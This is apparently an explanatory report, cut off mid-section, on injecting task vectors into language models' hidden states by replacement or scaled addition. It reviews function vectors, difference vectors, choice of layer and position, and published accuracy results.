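# Injecting task vectors into a language model: replacing the hidden state or adding to it

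## Task vectors and the two ways of injecting them

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The two example pairs are enough for the model to do this without an instruction to name a typical colour.

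While the model processes such a prompt, it forms a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, that represents the task. Researchers can copy this vector and inject it while the model processes a different prompt that contains no examples. On simple tasks, the model then often still gives the right answer. The two standard methods are to overwrite the numbers the model has computed at a certain point with the vector, or to multiply the vector by a coefficient and add it to those numbers. Which works better depends on the kind of vector, the layer and, for addition, the coefficient.

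### The same query with and without examples

In the prompt above, "Corn" is the query, the input that the model has to answer. The arrow after it is the separator, the token from which the model predicts the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text). Without the two example pairs, the prompt is just "Corn →", which is a zero-shot prompt because it has a query but no worked examples. The model still assigns a probability to every token that could come next, but "Soup", "Maize" or "CORN" would now be as sensible a continuation as "Yellow".

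Accuracy is usually much lower without examples. Hendel and colleagues report that LLaMA 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, named a country's capital correctly 86% of the time with examples and 17% without. For turning a verb into its "-ing" form, the figures were 96% and 0%. A few tasks hardly need the examples. The same model correctly gave the first item of a short list of letters 77% of the time without examples, presumably because starting the list again is a likely continuation anyway.

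A bigger model does not close the gap between accuracy with and without examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, kept only the test queries that a model answered correctly after ten examples, then removed the examples. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) then answered 5.5% of these queries correctly, and Llama 2 (70 billion) answered 8.2%. Both models could produce the answers, but the zero-shot prompt did not indicate which task to do. An injected vector has to supply that information.

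### What the model computes on the way to an answer

These models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, written h. LLaMA 7B, a smaller member of the same family, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

Every layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens: a head takes something from the hidden states of earlier tokens and writes it into that of the current one. The second is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token's hidden state separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that Todd and colleagues can write the hidden state of the last token after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

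h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here m_ℓ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and a_ℓj is the output of attention head j. The running sum through all the layers is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, the layers pass information to each other only through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Injection relies on these properties. A vector that a researcher puts into the stream at layer 12 is available to every later layer, just as if layer 12 had produced it.

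A normalisation layer before each sublayer also affects the arithmetic. It rescales the hidden state so that the sublayer receives mainly its direction and very little of its length. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the attention step as h + ATTN(LN(h)), where LN is the normalisation. Only the copy that goes into the sublayer is rescaled, while the stream keeps its length. Suppose that every number in the current token's h doubles. LN(h) is practically unchanged, so the heads add the same output as before, but they add it to a sum twice as long and turn its direction only about half as far. The effect of a vector that a researcher adds likewise depends on its length relative to the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their account because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a varying scale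 factor. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the scale factor accounts for most of the difficulty in choosing a coefficient.

The separator is the natural place to intervene because it is the last token, and the model computes its prediction from that token's hidden state. By the middle layers, the attention heads have brought information about the examples to that position. Other separators can replace the arrow. Todd and colleagues put the query after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:", so the final token of that template serves as the separator.

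### What a task vector is

Hendel and colleagues came to the idea from statistical learning theory. A linear classifier, once someone has trained it, is just a list of coefficients θ. To classify a new input x it computes θ · x, and the training data can go in the bin. They asked whether in-context learning has the same shape, that is, whether one can write the model's output on examples S and query x as

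T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where T is the transformer, A compresses the examples into a single vector θ = A(S), and f applies θ to the query without going back to the examples. In their proposal the lower layers at the separator do the work of A and the layers above do the work of f.

Injecting θ at the separator of a zero-shot prompt restores most of the accuracy that the examples gave, which is evidence that the model compresses the examples into θ. Attention heads at every layer have access to the examples, so the model could instead have compared "Corn" with "Apple" and "Lime" afresh each time, as a nearest-neighbour method would.

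A task vector is a vector extracted from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) on a prompt with examples of a task. Injecting the vector elsewhere makes the model do that task. Hendel and colleagues use a whole hidden state as the task vector, while Todd and colleagues use a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding that difference back to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the term because their motivation was similar. Papers such as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) still use it in the weight-space sense, and θ often stands for the weights themselves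 in those papers, so a reader who skims can easily confuse the two senses. In this report, a task vector always consists of activations, and injecting one doesn't change the weights.

### The two operations

Let h be the hidden state of the separator at the chosen layer of a zero-shot prompt, and θ the task vector. Replacement sets

h := θ

and scaled addition sets

h := h + αθ

where the coefficient α is a number that the researcher chooses. With hidden states of only two numbers, say h = (3, 1) and θ = (0, 2), replacement gives (0, 2). Scaled addition with α = 2 gives (3, 5), and with α = 0 it gives back (3, 1), the unmodified model. Addition thus has a dial that replacement lacks, and somebody has to set it.

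After either operation, the remaining layers run as usual. Neither operation changes the hidden states of the query's own tokens, so attention heads in later layers can still read "Corn" from its own position, even when replacement has erased the separator's original hidden state.

In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) present both formulas. Their system keeps a library of task vectors and injects one when it suits the query, so they had to choose an injection method. They credit replacement to Hendel and colleagues and addition, which they call linear combination, to Todd and colleagues.

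The formula in Todd and colleagues is h + v, with no coefficient, which is equivalent to fixing α at 1. In their main results, v is a function vector, whereas Wang and colleagues define θ as a hidden state and use the same θ in both formulas. The two operations were therefore introduced with different vectors, which the formulas alone don't show. A gap in accuracy between the two original papers could come from the operation or from the vector.

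The two operations also require different vectors, so a vector that works well for one can work poorly for the other. The separator's hidden state is h_icl when the prompt has examples and h_zs when it has none. Replacement uses θ in place of h_icl, so θ has to contain everything that the later layers need at that position. Addition keeps h_zs, so θ should be close to h_icl − h_zs, the change that the examples would have made. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a good task vector as one that approximates this difference.

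### Activation steering

Scaled addition has a large literature under the name activation steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs, with the weights fixed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it as h ← h + αv, which is the second formula with a different letter. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which the vector specifies a direction and the scaling determines the size of the intervention.

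A difference vector comes from a different source than a task vector. To push a model towards safe code, in an example from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, one runs it on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, averages the hidden states within each set at one layer, and subtracts the malicious average from the safe one. The resulting difference vector usually represents a trait or topic, such as joy, flattery or medicine, while a task vector represents a mapping from inputs to outputs. In most of their experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the difference vector at every token of the prompt, whereas a task vector normally goes in at the last token only.

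Even so, work on steering is the best source on what a coefficient does, because the later layers process any added vector by the same arithmetic, whatever its origin. With both steering and task vectors, too small a coefficient fails to produce the intended behaviour, and too large a one makes the model's output incoherent. Results that rest only on the formula and the normalisation layers should carry over to task vectors. The theorems that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove about moderate coefficients are less likely to carry over, because they assume a difference of averages and a much simplified model.

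### Why inject a vector at all

According to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), interventions of this sort began as experiments on what models represent. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier that can tell, from the hidden state at some layer, whether a prompt is about antonyms or capital cities. This shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. Todd and colleagues therefore looked for causal features rather than correlations. Injecting a vector tests whether it has a causal effect. If the model starts to produce antonyms on a prompt without examples, and only the vector has changed, then the vector is responsible.

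Ostermann and colleagues warn that successfully changing a model's behaviour does not prove that anyone has captured the reasoning underneath. An injected vector could produce the right answers through a different computation from the one the model uses when it has the examples in its prompt.

The other reason is that worked examples take up room in the prompt, and the model has to process them along with every new query. The problem is worse with images. *Where and What Matters* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, includes one with room for 8,192 tokens that uses 256 for each image, so 32 images would leave no room for text. A task vector adds no tokens. Ostermann and colleagues also note that in-context learning is sensitive to the phrasing and order of the examples. Using a task vector removes that source of instability, although a vector extracted from badly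 chosen examples may well inherit their faults. Fine-tuning would avoid the long prompts too, but it changes the weights and is hard to undo, whereas one can undo an injection by no longer adding the vector or replacing the hidden state with it.

Some later work replaces examples with vectors added outside the middle layers. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) presents STAVE, a method that trains two vectors for each task and adds them to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It adds one to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, and the other to most of the remaining tokens. The model's own weights stay frozen, and after training, the prompt contains no examples. Unlike STAVE's vectors, the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues introduced require no training. The model computes them in an ordinary pass over a prompt with examples,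 and the researcher only has to copy them out.

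## Extracting a vector and choosing where to inject it

The simplest way to obtain a task vector is to copy a hidden state. Hendel and colleagues run the model on a prompt with examples of the task and save the separator's hidden state after some layer L. The separator follows a query, so the prompt needs one, and by layer L the attention heads have also brought information about that query to the separator. If the query were "Corn", the vector might already contain part of the answer for corn. Hendel and colleagues therefore use a dummy query, such as "Plum", unrelated to the one the model will answer later. They also tried blocking attention to the query, which performed poorly.

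The resulting vector still contains some information about the dummy query and the particular examples. To measure their effect, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying both the examples and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the task affects the vector more than the specific examples and query do. All the prompts used the arrow format, though, so the experiment could not measure how much the vector depends on the format.

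### Averaging over many prompts

Averaging the separator's hidden state over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. Suppose each hidden state is s + e, where s is the same for all prompts of the task and e varies from prompt to prompt. If the e's are unrelated, the length of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with 100 prompts it is about a tenth of the length of a typical e.

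Everything in s survives. Besides the task, s contains the prompt format, the identity of the separator token, its place at the end of a long prompt, and whatever the model represents at that layer for almost any text. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) examined such averages with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few interpretable directions, or features. In Gemma 1 2B, an averaged vector activated more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task.

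Some of that clutter may come from the autoencoder, which was trained on single hidden states, not averages. A second experiment is more convincing because it measures the effect on the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues adjusted the weights of the features to preserve the vector's effect on zero-shot prompts while using as few features as possible. Across several Gemma models, they dropped 50–80% of the active features without losing the effect.

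An averaged vector is nearly as long as a hidden state. If the varying part e accounts for a fifth of a typical hidden state's squared length, the average is about 89% (√0.8) as long as that hidden state.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues started from the averaged hidden state and looked for something more selective. They considered only attention heads, since only these move information between tokens, and their procedure has five steps:

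1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples of task t, and average the output of every head at the last token. For head j in layer ℓ, with P_t the set of prompts, this gives ā_ℓj = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_ℓj(p).
2. Make 25 more prompts per task and shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that the pairs no longer follow a rule. Record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y on each shuffled prompt p̃.
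3. Run each shuffled prompt again with the output of a single head replaced by its average from step 1. The change in the probability of y is that head's causal indirect effect: CIE = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj)[y] − f(p̃)[y].
4. Average this effect over the shuffled prompts and over all tasks, rank the heads by the result, and keep the top ones as the set A.
5. Sum the averages of those heads for the task in question: v_t = Σ ā_ℓj, over the heads in A.

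Steps 2 to 4 apply causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component. A shuffled prompt has the same format, length and words as a proper one and lacks only a consistent task. A head that raises the probability of the right answer on a shuffled prompt is therefore probably supplying the task. The test is somewhat insensitive because a model can sometimes guess the task from wrong examples. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of the shuffled prompts correctly, which leaves less room for any head to show an effect.

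For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, step 3 takes about 200,000 runs across 18 tasks. These runs are needed only once per model, since the set A is the same for every task. A new task needs only the averages from step 1.

Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number. For larger models, they scaled the number roughly with the total number of heads, keeping 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The figure of 100 is an extrapolation from GPT-J, so it makes sense to try a few values when working with another model. A single head is not enough, since the strongest one in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points on average, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B by about 4.

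The sum combines heads from different layers, but the researcher adds all of it at one layer. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that every head writes into the same residual stream and that neighbouring layers represent things similarly. But GPT-J's top ten heads include one in layer 24, and Todd and colleagues usually inject at layer 9, so the injected vector includes something that the model would normally compute 15 layers later. The injection still works, although layers that far apart are not really neighbours.

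A function vector often contains information about what kind of word to output, as well as the task. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were " Moscow", " Bangkok" and " Paris". The vector must contribute more than this, because another vector they constructed to favour the same 100 tokens as the antonym vector produced antonyms about a tenth as often.

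A function vector is the sum of only about 2% of the heads' outputs, so its length has no fixed relation to the length of a hidden state. Anyone who plans to add a function vector to a hidden state should measure both lengths at the layer where it will be added.

### Difference vectors

A difference vector needs no search for heads. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, takes 15 inputs and writes each one twice in the same template, once after five worked examples and once without any. The vector is the average hidden state at the last token of the first set minus the average for the second, at one layer:

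θ = mean(h_icl) − mean(h_zs)

Nadaf calls the result a function vector, including in the paper's subtitle, but the method does not select heads, and the result is a difference vector in this report's terms.

The inputs, the template and the final token are the same in both sets, so subtraction should cancel most of their contribution. The remaining difference is the effect of having examples in the prompt, and the task is only part of that effect. A prompt with examples is also longer and more repetitive, and the model may well represent both properties at the last token.

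The length of a difference vector depends on how far the examples rotate the hidden state. If two hidden states have equal length r and cosine similarity c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), their difference has length r√(2 − 2c). The difference is 63% as long as either hidden state when c = 0.8, and 32% as long when c = 0.95.

Absolute vector lengths vary widely between model families. Nadaf's vectors averaged 20.5 in length in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 9.7 in Mistral 7B and 283 in Gemma 2 9B. A coefficient that works in one model is therefore little help in choosing one for another model unless one also knows the length of the hidden states.

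### Which vectors can replace a hidden state

A full-state vector suits replacement because it is a hidden state, or an average of several, from the same position and layer of a similar prompt. It contains the format, the separator's identity and other background information normally available to later layers at that position. The "clutter" that Kharlapenko and colleagues found is therefore at least partly useful for replacement.

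A function vector lacks nearly all of this background, since it leaves out the token's embedding, every multilayer perceptron and about 98% of the heads. Replacing a hidden state with it would give the next layer an input unlike anything the model produces on its own, and rescaling the vector to the right length would not restore the missing parts. A difference vector has the same problem, because the subtraction deliberately removes the background. Both vectors are contributions to a hidden state, and adding them to an existing one keeps its background. Todd and colleagues add the function vector this way, as if it were the output of one more attention head.

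A researcher can also add a full-state vector, as Todd and colleagues did in their first experiment. The model then receives a second copy of the background along with the task.

### What each example contributes

Whichever vector one extracts, its quality depends on the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether a function vector is simply the sum of what the individual examples contribute. They worked with the vector from a single prompt, without averaging over prompts. To isolate example i, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that example and the query, and summed the outputs of the same heads to get a vector v_i. They then fitted

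v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

by least squares, with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. Each weight therefore belongs to a position in the prompt, such as "third example", and not to a particular example.

In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted vector closely matched the actual one. Their cosine similarity averaged at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting the fitted vector into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the actual vector's effect. This test matters because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in the part that carries the task. The main experiments used three to ten examples, and a preliminary check on two tasks used twenty.

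On ordinary prompts, the heads attended most to the last examples in the prompt, although this bias weakened as the number of examples grew. Shuffling the order of the examples between prompts before averaging should keep the last ones from dominating the vector.

Clear examples are also more useful than ambiguous ones, which fit more than one task. For instance, a word already in capitals fits both "capitalise" and "copy". When a prompt contained two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the heads attended more to the clear ones. This preference was stronger when examples could attend to earlier ones than when the researchers blocked attention between examples. The model therefore partly filters out ambiguous examples, but a person choosing examples for extraction can leave them out.

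### When the prompt format changes

A vector is convenient only if it also works in prompts formatted differently from those it came from. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from prompts in a "Q:" and "A:" format and injected them into GPT-J on prompts in 20 other templates, with labels such as "input:" and "output:". Average zero-shot accuracy with the vectors was 40.0% in the new templates, compared with 57.5% in the original format. Without a vector, accuracy in the new templates was 6.2%. Changing the labels and line breaks therefore lowered accuracy by nearly a third, and the results varied widely between templates.

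Larger changes to the prompts alter the vector more. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, from three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, the same in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, and they grouped by format rather than by concept.

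In one example, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended in the query "salty". The model favoured the French translation. Adding an antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because it had encoded how a multiple-choice answer starts.

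Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from heads that respond to the concept in any format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same concept were more alike. In all four of their models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five by causal effect. The resulting concept vectors promoted "sweet" whether they came from English, French or multiple-choice prompts. But their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors, and they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Concept vectors are therefore a poor substitute when the prompt has no examples, and it is safer to extract a new function vector in the target format.

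Nadaf's results look much more favourable. Across six models and 12 tasks, with eight templates per task, moving a difference vector to a different template lowered performance by between 2 and 6 percentage points on average, counting only tasks on which the vectors worked at all. Whether the two templates were similar in style made no measurable difference. Subtraction may partly explain the small drop, since it cancels much of the template.

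The test was also easier because all the templates were open-ended and in English, and each one named its task, as in "The opposite of {X} is". Llama 3.1 8B already answered 46% of the antonym prompts correctly without examples or a vector. A vector that only made the model answer directly, in the expected form, would have transferred well to these templates but would fail on a prompt that did not name the task.

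The extraction template made a large difference. On the same model, antonym vectors from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" reached 92% accuracy in their own template, and vectors from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%. Vectors that worked well in their own template also tended to work well in others (correlation of at least 0.80 in every model). Cosine similarity between two templates' vectors predicted almost nothing once the task was known. It is therefore worth testing a vector in its own template first and extracting a new one from another template if it performs badly.

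### Choosing the layer

A full-state vector normally goes back in at the layer it came from, so there is only one layer to choose. It has to be deep enough for the heads to have collected the task from the examples, and early enough for the remaining layers to carry it out. For a function vector, the injection layer only has to be early enough, because step 5 has already gathered the outputs of heads throughout the model.

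Function vectors stopped working well when injected past a point between layers 20 and 25 of the 40 in Llama 2 13B, and past layer 48 of the 80 in the 70B model. This suggests that later layers have to compute the answer from the vector and the query, and that too few layers remain near the output to do so. If the vector simply added the answer to the residual stream, injecting it at a late layer would work as well as injecting it at an early one.

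The most reliable way to choose the injection layer is to test them all. Hendel and colleagues inject the vector at each layer in turn, measure accuracy on a development set, and keep the best layer. This takes little compute because zero-shot prompts are short. The development queries should be separate from the test queries, because picking the best of 32 layers on a small set slightly inflates that layer's measured accuracy. Nadaf reports the best accuracies over all layers and coefficients tried, so they are probably slightly too high for the same reason.

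Todd and colleagues mostly skip the sweep and inject at about a third of the model's depth, which they found works well. The table compares this rule with the layers chosen in other studies.

| Source | Model | Vector and task | Layer | Share of depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | function vector, all tasks | 9 of 28 | 32% |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | function vector, all tasks | 11 of 32 | 34% |
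| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | function vector, all tasks | 26 of 80 | 33% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Gemma 1 2B | averaged hidden state, all tasks | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1 8B | difference vector, antonyms | 11.0 of 32 | 34% |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1 8B | difference vector, capitals | 6.5 of 32 | 20% |
| Nadaf | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | difference vector, capitals | 5.2 of 32 | 16% |
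| Nadaf | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | difference vector, past tense | 13.8 of 32 | 43% |

Nadaf's figures include decimals because they are averages. A third of the depth is exactly right for antonyms, too deep for capitals and a little too shallow for the past tense, all in versions of the same model. The rule is a good starting point for a sweep, but using it instead of a sweep is risky. For full-state vectors, it may also not hold across models of different depths. Hendel and colleagues found that LLaMA models with different numbers of layers all peaked at a similar layer, whereas a fixed fraction would predict a later peak in deeper models.

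The best layer varies by task, so a system that handles many tasks can store a layer with each vector. The *ELICIT* library does this, so the sweep runs when someone adds a task.

Injecting a task vector at the layer where the answer first becomes readable would be far too late. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to show which tokens already rank highest. Nadaf counted an answer as readable from the first layer at which it was among the top ten tokens for at least 10% of queries. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that was layer 24 for the past tense, about 10 layers after the best injection layer, and layer 30 for capitals, almost 25 layers after.

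The size of the gap is less certain because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector and scored only the next token, but counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The abstract also gives layers 2 to 8 as the best for injection, which fits the averages for capitals but not for antonyms or the past tense.

Another experiment in the same paper covers all three model families. Nadaf swapped hidden states, one layer at a time, between runs with a vector from the matching template and runs with one from the wrong template. The swap restored the most accuracy at layers 12–18 in Llama, 24–32 in Llama Instruct, 14–22 in Mistral and 22–36 in Gemma. Nadaf concludes that these ranges broadly agree with the best injection layers, but for Llama Instruct the two are far apart. A plausible reason is that a hidden state from layer 28 contains the results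 of the computation that the vector started, so copying it can succeed at a layer where injecting the vector would fail. Finding the best injection layer therefore still requires an injection sweep.

### Choosing the position

Kharlapenko and colleagues found independent support for injecting at the last token, the usual position for a task vector. They identified the features in Gemma 1 2B that make the model carry out a task and measured where those features were active in prompts with examples. Almost 90% of the activity fell on the arrows, and most of the rest on the example outputs.

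An injection at the last prompt token directly affects only the prediction of the answer's first token, even if the answer has several. This limitation does not show up in results on single-word tasks, because Hendel and colleagues use only one-token answers, and Todd and colleagues score only the first token of a longer one. When Todd and colleagues let GPT-J write freely, they added the vector at the last prompt token and at each token the model generated.

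Repeated injection keeps the task active after the answer is complete. With the English–French vector, GPT-J completed a sentence about the word "link" with "lien", and then continued in French. For short answers, this is easy to avoid by stopping the injection once the answer is finished. Adding a task vector at every token of the prompt, as is often done in activation steering, would also change the hidden states of the query, which the later layers still need.

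## Replacing the hidden state

Replacement overwrites a single hidden state and then lets the model carry on. Take the colour task in LLaMA 7B, and suppose that a sweep over the layers has picked layer 14 of 32. The procedure that Hendel and colleagues introduced then has four steps:

1. Run the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer 14. This is θ, and "Plum" is the dummy query.
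2. Start a new run on "Corn →" alone and let the first 14 layers process it.
3. Overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ.
4. Let layers 15 to 32 run, and read the prediction from the arrow.

The new prompt has no examples, so layers 15 to 32 can get the task only from θ. Apart from the effects of token position, this is equivalent to keeping the examples in the prompt and blocking attention to them from layer 15 upwards.

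Step 3 removes all trace of the original token, so that token does not have to be an arrow. Nothing that happens at the arrow can change the hidden state of "Corn", because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

From layer 15 on, the attention heads at the arrow use θ to determine what to attend to, and they copy information from "Corn". The model therefore combines the task with the query only after the replacement, and the remaining layers have to turn "typical colour" and "corn" into "Yellow".

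### Why late replacement fails

When the prompt contains examples, the heads also move information about the query to the separator over a range of layers. If they have mostly finished by layer 20, replacing the hidden state there also replaces the arrow's information about corn with information about plums. The heads above layer 20 may not move the query information again, because in an ordinary run it would already be at the arrow.

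Accuracy should rise from the zero-shot level, peak somewhere between the first and last layers, and fall again. Before the first layer, θ is just the embedding of the arrow, which is identical in both prompts, so replacement leaves accuracy at the zero-shot level. After the last layer, θ is the state from which the model predicted the colour of plums, so the model will answer "Purple" to every query and be right only when the query has the same answer as the dummy query.

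Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer in each LLaMA model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, averaged accuracy over six tasks in Llama 2 7B and found that it rose up to layer 14 and then declined. They attribute the decline mainly to the answer the model has already predicted for the dummy query. In a separate test, they changed either the examples or the dummy query 100 times, and accuracy varied more with the dummy query.

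The curve alone would not show what causes the decline. Function vectors also stop working when added at late layers, although addition deletes nothing, so part of the decline probably comes from having too few layers left to compute the answer. The model's wrong answers help distinguish the causes. If it keeps giving the dummy query's answer, the replacement is too late. If it answers as it would with no vector, the replacement is probably too early, or the vector is weak.

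Averaging θ over many dummy queries dilutes the information about plums, but it can't restore the information about corn.

### How much accuracy replacement preserves

Hendel and colleagues tested replacement on 18 tasks with single-token answers: manipulating letters and lists, translating words, changing grammatical form and recalling facts. They used seven open models: LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), GPT-J, and Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion).

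Replacement kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. For LLaMA 13B, accuracy across the individual tasks averaged 79% with replacement, 87% with examples and 15% with neither.

These averages conceal a wide spread:

| Model | Task | Neither | Replacement | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
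| GPT-J | next letter | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| LLaMA 13B | verb to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| LLaMA 13B | country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| LLaMA 30B | last item of a list | 2% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-J | letter to lowercase | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Spanish to English | 8% | 76% | 82% |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

Nearly all the figures for replacement are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test queries per task. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the large gaps are real. Pythia 2.8B translated into English almost as well with the vector as with examples, but lost most of its accuracy when translating into Spanish. GPT-J did well on the uppercase task (94%) and badly on the lowercase one, a difference that would be hard to predict from the tasks.

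These results are from 2023, on models that are small by current standards, and Li and colleagues later reproduced them only in part. They ran the same method on 12 tasks, mostly with single words or names as queries. In Llama 2 7B, replacement averaged 69.4%, compared with 83.1% for ten examples in the prompt, so it kept 84% of the accuracy. In GPT-J, it averaged 41.4% compared with 73.1%, so it kept only 57%. On a task used in both studies, naming capitals, GPT-J was correct 72% of the time in the original study but 31.6% in the later one. Both teams used dummy queries and chose the layer on a development set, so the difference may come from the data or from the particular examples and dummy queries. Measuring the loss of accuracy on one's own task is therefore safer than assuming it will be 10–20%.

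Some tasks may leave no usable vector at the separator. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) confirms that replacement works for a task based on factual knowledge, and works best in the layers where accuracy jumps. On a categorisation task with two categories, however, replacement left accuracy near the chance level of 50%.

How a model was trained also seems to matter. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to predict the output of a linear function from examples. In a three-layer model, replacement gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random prediction, but the model did better with the examples in the prompt. Replacement worked only when the prompts had no separator between input and output and began with a special token where the vector was injected. With an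 arrow-like separator, they found no sign of a task vector.

Yang and colleagues suggest that large language models summarise the task at the arrow because they have already learned what an arrow means. A small model that has never seen ordinary text has not learned this. In deeper models, the task seemed to spread over several layers, which made any single vector less useful. The researchers corrected this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded accurate predictions after the vector replaced the hidden state. So the transformer architecture does not guarantee a good vector at one known place, even when the model performs the task well from examples.

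### Conflicting tasks

Hendel and colleagues also took vectors from examples of one task and injected them into prompts that contained examples of another. Both tasks took the same inputs, so they could tell from the answer which task the model had done.

| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A without the vector | Accuracy on B with the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| next letter | letter to uppercase | 92% | 77% |
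| last item of a list | first item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| verb to past tense | verb to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The examples of task A were still in the prompt, so the heads above the injection layer could have attended to them. Mostly they did not, or not enough to change the answer. This supports the view that, on simple tasks, the later layers get the task from the separator rather than the examples.

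But the test does not show that a task vector can override a competing record of another task in the same hidden state. By the injection layer, the separator's hidden state contained a record of task A, and replacement deleted it. After that, only the examples themselves could lead the model to perform task A. Addition would leave the record in place, so these figures are weak evidence about which task the model would then perform.

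The pair of list tasks is also weaker evidence than the other two pairs. With no examples and no vector, the LLaMA models give the first item of a list 77% to 96% of the time, so deleting the record of task A might be enough to produce that answer. Uppercase letters and "-ing" forms don't have this problem, because the models almost never produce them unprompted. The published accuracies also don't show whether the model's remaining answers followed task A or neither task.

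An experiment on a much simpler model gives a similar result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies a small transformer that predicts the next state in a sequence. Each sequence follows its own table of transition probabilities, which plays the part of the task. Overwriting the output of the second attention layer with the output from another sequence produced predictions that resembled those of a predictor that takes the table from one sequence and the current state from the other.

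Replacement can also inject a blend of two tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, extracted vectors for two tasks from Llama 3 8B and set the hidden state to

h := λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

with λ between 0 and 1. For the query "{op1}@{op2}=", where op1 and op2 stand for two inputs, one task was to copy the first and the other was to copy the second. As λ changed, probability moved from one task's answer to the other's. The change was less even than when they varied the share of examples of each task in a prompt, and more probability went to answers that fitted neither task. For translating numbers into German and Italian, those irrelevant answers took up a large share of the total, although the two correct translations usually remained the most likely single answers. Replacement therefore does allow some adjustment, but λ sets the balance between tasks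 and not the strength of the intervention.

### Replacing several components at once

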